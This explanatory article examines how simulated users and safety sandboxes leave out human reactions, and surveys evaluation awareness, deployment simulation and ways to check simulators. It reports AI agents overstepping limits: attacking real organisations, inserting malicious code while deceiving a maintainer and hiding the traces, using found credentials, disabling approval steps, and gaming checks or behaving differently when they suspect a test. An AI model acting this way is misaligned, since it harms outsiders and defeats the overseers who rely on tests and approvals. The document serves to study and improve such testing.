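Petersson says in his talk that fully imitating real customers is "pretty much impossible." His company, Andon Labs, now also copies a real business, including the agent's history, and lets the copy continue in simulation. It first used this method after Gemini, running a real radio station, agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs repeated the request 25 times with each of four models in copies of the station. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

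This turns a single incident into a repeatable test. Petersson reports that agents are much less likely to notice the simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method works best for judging an agent's immediate response to something a real person has already said. After the agent replies, the people it deals with have to be simulated, because the copy contains no record of how a real customer would have reacted.

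## Safety tests: what a sandbox leaves out besides users

Developers also use simulated environments to test whether an agent will do something dangerous or forbidden. These tests run in an evaluation sandbox, a closed environment with stand-ins for the files, tools and people of a real job. The agent gets a task and an opportunity to break a rule, and a program or a second model checks whether it did.

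OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, gives several examples. One test starts partway through an office task, just after a second model that reviews risky commands has blocked one. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the task, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's set-up. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the agent gets a very hard hacking exercise, with an easier prize planted in a part of the system it has no permission to attack. Sol went after the planted prize in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

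Leaving people out of a sandbox is less of a problem for a safety test than for a customer-service test, because a grader can see that an agent has retried a blocked command even if nobody reacts. But an agent usually keeps going after it breaks a rule, and what it does next can depend on whether anyone objects.

### People who object, and effects that outlast the run

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally showed what a real objection can add to a safety test. AISI was running hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43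 of the runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

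A closed sandbox would not have produced that refusal. If the simulated project had no maintainer, the run would have ended with an unanswered request, which a grader could still count as an attempted attack. If a language model had played the maintainer, the outcome would have depended on how readily that model refused suspicious requests, and the simulated customers in earlier sections were mostly too cooperative.

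The public objection to the code also led the agent to edit its earlier activity to look harmless and to consider continuing under a new identity. An unanswered request could not have shown this behaviour, so a test of whether an agent covers its tracks needs somebody for the agent to hide them from.

The agents' actions also affected later runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. This can't happen in a sandbox that is reset to the same state before every run. Because of this reuse, the 10 runs were not independent, so they don't show that an agent has an 8% chance of doing this. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity.

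The exercise itself contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But the behaviour also appeared in some runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution.

AISI later built a fully simulated test around the same kind of attack and used it on Astra before release. Language models generated the response to every tool call, and Astra could not reach any real systems. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

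Astra often asked the user for permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A supervisor who said no might have stopped some of those attacks, while one who approved requests without reading them might have allowed more. The test therefore measures how Astra behaves when nobody answers its requests, which is realistic for an agent left running overnight but less so for one working beside a colleague.

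### The ordinary clutter of work

Real work also involves old files, half-finished changes, services that fail briefly, and permissions nobody remembers granting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that one coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on things outside the conversation. They add that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A sandbox in which every tool works therefore leaves out one cause of the misbehaviour it is meant to detect.

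Clutter gives an agent chances to misbehave that a test designer might not think of. OpenAI ran Astra on tasks reconstructed from those of its own employees. In one, the user asked only for help debugging duplicate notifications, but Astra found a secret credential in a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper with far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off the approval step. Any damage from those permissions would come after the test had ended.

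OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed in a long-running model, whose internal use it had paused after several incidents. It argues that a test is most useful when its tasks match real ones in kind and length, and reports that safer behaviour in use followed better results on these tests. Such tests cover failures that somebody has already noticed.

### When a model suspects a test

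A sandbox without clutter is also easier for a model to recognise. Test awareness, usually called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in several ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also used a monitoring model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how somebody would grade or oversee its work.

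| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of coding problems | 100% | 29.06% |

The model's judgments depended largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named as a solution. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out its abilities.

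Telling tests from real use is harder when the tests are more varied. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. But a model that recognises a test when asked might not do so otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

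Other researchers count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Apollo tested Astra a year later, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single trend.

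In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days with it.

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The Mythos 5 card describes that model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized", so counting written remarks would miss some of it.

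Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots, including on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused that difference and arose in half of all episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of 31.5% for a model that acted unsafely 39% of the time in real use. But the episodes could differ in other ways, such as how obvious the hazard was. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, then decided that it was probably meant to do the task, and did it.

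Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that are associated with suspecting a test. According to the company's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and other tests changed little. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks staged may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case suppressing the signals also removed a safeguard that works in real use.

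Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model may decide that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness.

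### When a model takes the real world for a test

The opposite mistake, treating a connected environment as an isolated one, caused real damage in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it.

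Anthropic says that the models took the real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. The three models then behaved differently as evidence to the contrary accumulated:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any.
- **Mythos 5** noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems, and it took the automated scanners that installed the software for scripted parts of the test.
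- **An internal research model** treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it realised that the one it had broken into had no connection with the exercise.

Mythos 5 got responses from the real world but mistook them for part of the simulation. People did not intervene either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions, whereas AISI's agent encountered a maintainer who was paying attention.

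Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been given false information about where they were. This is a fair account of how the incidents began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that these were three isolated incidents under different conditions, not a controlled comparison.

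A more realistic sandbox makes it harder for a model to tell from appearances that it has left the test. Hacking tests commonly contain realistic details, so a real company's website doesn't look clearly different from a simulated one.

This affects how to interpret AISI's simulated test of Astra. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outsiders only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are much weaker evidence about real use. But Mythos 5 was confident that it was in a simulation when it was not. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was still running experiments to find out how much the belief mattered. AISI also said it could not yet tell when the agents in its July incident had understood that their actions were real.

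### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test realistic is to take it from real use. OpenAI researchers proposed "production evaluations" in December 2025. They removed the last reply from a real conversation and had a different model write a new one. The 2026 study by Williams and colleagues develops this into a forecast of how a new model will behave after release, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

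1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model count each tracked kind, and treat its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

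The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

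Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and developers most need a warning in those categories. The team finalized these forecasts before looking at the real results, although it had improved the method after the model's release.

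The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the system that generated the test replies and the one that served real users. They estimate that without those differences, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

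The method largely solves test awareness for ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools need an environment to act on. For coding tasks, the team used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and past tool responses. Asked to pick the real session from a pair, a judging model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

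That figure was lower for Astra. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, the judge took the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might.

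### What a replayed user cannot do

The users in these conversations are real, but their reactions end where the researchers cut the conversation off. If the new model then gives a misleading or tiresome answer, the user can't correct it, complain or leave. The user's earlier messages were also reactions to the old model.

Testing a new model on conversations that users began with an older one seems to matter little for the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked. They compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4 itself. The mismatch caused smaller errors than the differences between the two systems did. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns brought no meaningful improvement.

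However, the graders labelled only the model's final reply. They could catch a lie or a forbidden answer this way, but not a habit that drives people away through repetition, such as constantly asking for confirmation. The sample also includes few people who left early. The team drew messages at random, so a person who stayed for 20 messages was 20 times as likely to appear as one who gave up after the first.

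Rare failures are easy to miss too. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Users may also ask a model with new abilities for things that nobody asked of the old model.

Outside researchers usually can't get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection that the Berkeley team used to build its fitted simulator. The typical error only rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, even though the WildChat conversations were much older. Outside researchers can therefore run rough checks for chat, but Williams and colleagues didn't test whether public data would work for agents.

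### Whether this is the same fault as missing dropout

Safety sandboxes arguably have the same fault as simulated customers. A simulated parent who never loses interest and a simulated software project without a maintainer both leave out how people would react to the agent's actions, so the agent meets less resistance in the test than it will in use. The obvious remedy for both is to find out how people react and simulate those reactions.

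An agent trained on simulated customers who can't leave picks up its habits without noticing anything unusual, and will probably behave the same way with real people. But an agent that detects a sandbox may behave differently outside it. How much this distorts a test's results depends on the agent as well as the sandbox, so a test that worked for one model can fail for a successor that is better at detecting sandboxes, even if nobody has changed the test.

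Both arguments are sound because they concern separate faults, and a test can have one without the other. OpenAI's replayed chats are hard to tell from real ones, but the user in them can't answer. AISI's agents dealt with real people who could refuse them, but AISI still doesn't know whether the agents believed those people were real. The two faults can also occur together outside safety testing, as when Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a refund in the simulated shop because it had worked out that the customer didn't exist.

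## How to check a simulator or sandbox for missing feedback

Before releasing an agent, developers can look for reactions that simulated users lack. The seven checks below are ordered from least effort to most, starting with one that needs no data and ending with a comparison with real use after release. Most of them can't show whether an agent suspects it is in a test.

### List the reactions and look for each one

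The first check is to write down what people do when an agent serves them badly. They might ignore its messages, answer curtly, complain, haggle, ask for a human, leave, or warn others. For a safety sandbox, the list should also include outsiders who refuse a request and effects that last into later runs. The developer then asks four questions about each reaction:

- **Does the simulator remember what causes it?** Customers in the original *Vending-Bench* came back at the usual rate after a month of empty shelves, so they could never give up on the shop.
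- **Can the agent's actions make it more or less likely?** In *MIMESIS*, the assigned scenario determines whether a user should abandon the conversation.
- **Can it happen at the settings in use?** One version of the step-count simulator had a dropout rule with a threshold that no participant could cross.
- **Does it cost the agent anything?** The judges in the Berkeley experiment scored only the conversation that took place, so an assistant lost little when a user left early.

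This check takes a few hours and works best when the simulator follows written rules. A simulator built on a language model has no such rules to inspect, and it may never show a reaction that its prompt allows. The Berkeley role-players, for example, were allowed to leave but almost never did. Developers also can't list reactions they haven't thought of, and few people would have predicted a joking request for a tungsten cube.

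### Check that the simulated user follows its instructions

The next check needs only the simulator's instructions and some sample conversations. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) applied it to 375 customer-service tasks from the *τ-bench* family, covering telecoms, airlines, shops and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven language models took turns playing the customer.

A language model turned each customer's instructions into four to eight rules, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it. A second model reviewed the rules, and the first then graded the conversations. The score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer broke none of the rules that applied. Scores ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%.

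The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. The success rate was a poor guide to whether the customer followed its instructions, since the customer violated them in 24.4% of the successful conversations. On the telecoms tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its rules in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

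The simulated customers' most common violation was giving information too early. This barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. An agent trained with such customers would earn the full reward with less practice at finding information itself.

Jain and Sandhu state that their score measures how well a simulated customer follows instructions, not how realistic it is. The instructions require the customer to continue until the goal is met, so stopping early lowers the score even when the agent is tiresome. A simulated customer who never loses patience can therefore get a perfect score. The check is useful for finding customers who invent facts or forget their goal, but it can hide a simulator's failure to reproduce customers giving up.

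The grading can also miss a customer's failure to act, because it judges what the customer says. In 54 of 658 telecoms conversations, the customer failed to carry out a required action on the simulated phone, and 23 of those conversations still passed every applicable rule. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tested personas on 2,460 tasks, likewise concludes that conversation alone doesn't show whether a model will act in character. For example, a simulated shopper may sound impatient but still answer every question.

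### Compare the behaviour of real and simulated users

If developers have records of real users, they can check whether simulated users do the same things equally often. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri and colleagues had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave feedback and supplied background. The researchers converted these descriptions into lists of numbers, which they grouped into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

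Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It has a forward and a backward version:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) × log[P(c) / Q(c)]

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(c) × log[Q(c) / P(c)].

The forward version is large when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, and the backward version is large when simulated users often do something that real users rarely do. The example below uses invented shares and natural logarithms.

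| Behaviour | Real users | Simulated users | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues politely | 60% | 70% | −0.092 | 0.108 |
| Answers curtly | 30% | 29% | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Gives up | 10% | 1% | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.148 | 0.075 |

The shortage of simulated users who give up accounts for most of the forward divergence but slightly reduces the backward one. A developer checking for missing feedback should therefore look mainly at the forward one. If no simulated user ever gave up, the forward divergence would be infinite, so researchers add a small amount to every cluster before calculating it.

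The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing *P* and *Q* with their average, *M*:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

Mehri and colleagues calculated it for 24 simulators. On coding tasks, the best one scored 0.246, while two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028. The best simulator often left out terse, businesslike messages and added enthusiasm and thanks that real users rarely expressed. Many of the simulators behaved much like one another, so cross-simulator tests are more likely to share an omission.

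How close a simulator looks to real users depends on what the researchers compare. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations were about the same subjects. None of their behaviour categories specifically covers when or why a user left.

The *realsim* framework measures more specific behaviour. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used it to compare about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on eight dimensions, including feedback, emotion, errors and length. For categories such as types of feedback, they used the total variation distance, which is the share of cases that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. This distance is 10% in the table above. For quantities such as the number of messages, they used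 the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values would have to shift for the distributions to match.

The distance for feedback was 45.4% when GPT-4o-mini played a generic user and 6.7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The prompted models gave far more positive feedback than people did.

When simulating users, GPT-4o-mini averaged 7.01 messages per conversation, the same as people. But Liu and colleagues had selected real conversations with at least four user messages, prevented simulated users from leaving before the fourth, and stopped every simulation after the tenth. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a simulator leaves out people who quit after one or two messages. A developer should check how researchers selected and cut the conversations before trusting a match in length.

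### Plant a fault to see whether the check finds it

Developers can test the checks themselves by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using replays of real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games. They planted ten faults in the simulated users, one at a time, such as approving broken work or stopping too early.

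Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it in response to the gaps they found, so it still needs testing on faults that somebody else chooses.

Cutting conversations short improved some of the scores for similarity to real users, because the undamaged simulator's conversations were longer on average than real ones. None of the ten planted faults removed a user's ability to tire or leave, so even a perfect result would not show that the measures can detect those omissions. A developer could test this for leaving by taking a simulator whose users can leave, turning that ability off, and seeing whether the score falls.

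One of the new measures is especially relevant because it looks at what users do after the agent makes an error. It calculates how much more often users respond negatively after an error than at other times:

Δ = P(negative response after an error) − P(negative response otherwise).

The score is 100 × (1 − |Δ for simulated users − Δ for real users| / 2). It improves on the User-Sim Index, which counts signs of frustration without checking what caused them. But the score can be high even when simulated users don't react to errors at all. Suppose real users respond negatively 60% of the time after an error and 20% otherwise, while simulated users do so 35% of the time in both cases. The simulated users would still score 80 out of 100. Reporting the two differences, here 0.40 for real users and 0 for simulated users, is better than reporting the score.

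### Give the simulated users a bad agent

Most records show people dealing with an agent that works fairly well, so a simulator can match those records without ever reacting to a bad agent. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this reaction directly, using two shopping assistants, one helpful and one deliberately confusing. The confusing one had a worse product search, misread keywords and dwelt on trivia.

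The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the shopping tasks to the good assistant and 20% to the bad one. They collected 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants, who didn't know there were two assistants. After each task, participants reread the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good one and 0.23 with the bad one.

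Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators, all based on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, which included permission to quit if annoyed. Another looked up three similar human conversations before each message and used them as examples. The third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the main test, the two simulators that used human data had access only to conversations with the good assistant, and then had to talk to the bad one.

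Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a Google blog post about the study, that the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. The other two showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. This is encouraging evidence that a simulator can learn from real conversations how to react to an agent it has not encountered before.

The same two simulators were still easy to tell apart from people. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. Sounding human is a separate ability from reacting to bad service, and the reaction matters more for finding missing feedback.

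The study used a language model to judge frustration in the simulated conversations. Its ratings correlated only weakly (0.168) with the frustration participants reported. Human observers did no better (0.12), so the weak correlation is partly because people don't always write down their annoyance. The language model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Developers should therefore use the same judge for real and simulated conversations, and also count actions such as rejecting a recommendation or leaving.

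Participants knew the assistant was an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, which may have made them more patient than real shoppers. The study also tried only one kind of bad assistant, so a simulator could pass the check even if its simulated users would tolerate an agent that sends ten reminders a day. A developer can adapt the check by using a bad agent with the behavior that worries them most. Without human data, the check can show whether simulated users become more annoyed, but not whether they become as annoyed as real users would.

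### Add the reaction and see whether the choice changes

If a reaction is missing and nobody knows its true strength, a developer can add it at several strengths and compare the agents again. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) did this by making the simulated customers in *τ-bench* impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent.

To give a simulated customer a trait such as impatience, researchers took four pairs of replies that differed mainly in that trait, measured how the language model's internal activity differed between the two replies in each pair, and added that difference while the model wrote the customer's messages. In ten-turn conversations, human judges found that a trait stayed steady or grew in 77.2% of cases with this method, but faded in 94.3% of cases when the customer had only been prompted to show it.

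The table shows how much each agent's success rate fell, relative to its original rate, when the customer was impatient.

| Agent | Shop tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −62.6% | −22.5% |
| Kimi K2 | −31.2% | −6.2% |
| GPT-4o | −25.9% | −4.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | −2.6% | −12.8% |

Differences this large could change which agent looks best. If one agent started at 80% and lost 62.6% of that, it would end at 30%. Another that started at 60% and lost 2.6% would end at 58%. (The starting rates are invented.)

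The exact sizes of the drops may be unreliable, because He and colleagues describe the largest as 46%, which matches their full results for the other three agents but not for GPT-5. They also didn't measure how often real customers are this impatient. Their test therefore shows that the choice of agent may depend on customers' impatience, but it doesn't show which agent would serve real customers better. *ECom-Bench* (2025) reports a smaller effect in online-shop support. When the simulated customer's patience changed from high to low, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 58.3% to 48.1% on 20 tasks chosen because personas mattered in them.

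The messaging example from the beginning shows how far this check can go without an accurate estimate. The true chances of leaving each day were 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% for one, two, three and four messages. Suppose the developer doesn't know these rates and multiplies all four by a number *k*. At *k* = 0 nobody leaves, and at *k* = 1 the rates are correct. The expected total over 100 days becomes

b × [1 − (1 − kh)¹⁰⁰] / (kh).

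| *k* | Chance of leaving each day at four messages | Total with one message | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | **100.0** |
| 0.03 | 0.24% | 49.3 | 77.7 | **89.6** | 89.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 47.6 | 72.6 | **78.4** | 69.0 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 39.4 | **50.7** | 41.2 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 8% | 31.7 | **34.7** | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16% | **21.7** | 19.7 | 11.9 | 6.2 |

Four messages a day is the best choice until *k* reaches about 0.027, at which point 0.21% of users leave each day if sent four messages. Three is best from there to about 0.19, and two is best from there to about 1.4. The developer can therefore be wrong about the leaving rates by a factor of several and still correctly choose two. To reject four, they only need to know that sending four makes more than about one user in 500 leave each day.

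This calculation assumes that leaving rates rise with the number of messages in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8. If people left at the same rate however many messages they received, four messages would be best at any value of *k*. A careful developer would also vary how steeply the rates rise, and let them change over time in case annoyance builds up. The check covers only reactions that somebody has thought to add to the simulator.

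### Repeat a small part of the test with people

A small human study can often settle the question that the sensitivity calculation leaves open. Suppose 100 people receive four messages a day for a week. At the true rate of 8% a day, about 44 would leave. At the rate where four messages stops being the best choice, only one or two would leave. By counting departures, the developer could reject four messages after a week, whereas the one-week trial described earlier would have picked the wrong policy if it had only added up the benefits.

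Showing that a reaction is rare takes many more people. If 60 people use an agent and none leaves, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.21% leave each day, the developer would need about 1,400 person-days with no departures, such as 200 people using the agent for a week.

When an agent succeeds in about 64% of 100 test conversations, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A test of that size can detect the largest gap between people and simulated customers in the Carnegie Mellon study, but it is too small to choose between two agents whose success rates are three points apart.

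For the study to capture the reaction, participants should be free to quit without losing their payment, and the researchers should record departures instead of discarding them. Varying the agent's behaviour also helps, and may reveal more than recruiting several kinds of user. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes 2,000 simulated conversations in which the user's goals partly conflicted with the AI's, followed by studies with real people. The simulations reproduced the effects of users' personalities relatively well, but may have missed how strongly people respond to the AI's visible characteristics.

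### Compare the predictions with real use

For the last check, a developer should write down before release how often they expect users to complain, stop replying and return, and then compare these predictions with what happens after release. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) treats simulation as a complement to user studies and to observing people on a live system.

For the reasons given in the matchmaking example, the comparison should group cases by what the agent had just done, not by how the conversation ended.

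Some random variation in the agent's behaviour makes the comparison much more informative, because it shows how similar users react to different actions. A small release limits the harm if the predictions are wrong. Some reactions may take months to appear, as Google found with ads. Releasing the agent is the only check here that can reveal reactions nobody anticipated among ordinary users, but it exposes those users to any harm that results.

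### Why old records may not predict reactions to a new agent

Real records can improve a simulator, but they come from people dealing with a particular agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead a developer who labels recorded conversations by outcome and trains a simulator to act out the labels.

In their example, an agent recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator learns to play either a customer who will buy or one who won't, and the developer has it play each half the time, to match the records. A new agent that always recommends the better product would succeed 80% of the time with real customers. In simulation, its success rate stays at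 50%, because whether each simulated customer buys is in effect fixed before the agent says anything.

The same can happen with labels that look like personality traits. A person described as "easily frustrated" may have been frustrated only because the agent was unhelpful. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this as one of their planted faults, turning people's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a lasting trait. This reduced the agreement between the simulated and reference rankings of agents by 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The effect is small, but they measured it in only one setting.

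The error can also grow with the length of the conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues consider the ratio between how likely a user's replies really are and how likely the simulator makes them. A ratio of 1 throughout would mean a perfect match. They prove that if every turn adds a variance of at least η to this ratio, its variance after *T* turns is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1.

With η = 0.1, this is 1.6 after 10 turns and 16.4 after 30. A few long conversations could then dominate any correction to the simulated results.

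Their remedies change the simulator's inputs. Developers can include only user traits that were fixed before the conversation, update the user's mood at each turn from what has happened so far, or add information about the new agent's policy. To test whether an agent can calm people down, for example, they would specify an impatient user and let the agent's behaviour determine whether that user gets angry.

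The proof applies to simulators trained on labels taken from whole conversations. A simulator that predicts each message only from the earlier ones avoids this bias, but it still has no examples of reactions to things the old agent never did. If the old messaging agent sent at most two messages a day, its records would show leaving rates of 1% for one message and 2% for two. Extending that line gives 4% for four messages, half the true rate. The developer would still choose two messages, but only because the choice doesn't depend on the exact rate. *ConvApparel* shows that a fitted simulator can sometimes react sensibly to unfamiliar behaviour. Only new data from people can establish whether it reacts as strongly as they do.

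### What regulators ask of driving simulators

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their safety case but requires evidence that the simulation is credible. The evidence must cover what the simulation can and can't do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and software are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. It includes comparisons with physical tests, an analysis of which inputs affect the results most, and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

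Much of this would also apply to simulated people. The developer of the messaging agent would have to state that the simulator doesn't include dropout, show how adding it changes the choice of policy, and compare the simulated dropout rates with those of real users. Physical tests are easier to repeat than tests with people, however, because a bad experience with one agent can change how a person responds to the next.

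The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't set out a comparable procedure for showing that simulated users are credible. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer because it asks developers of the most capable models to make sure their evaluation results hold outside the test environment, but it has no specific requirements for simulated users either.
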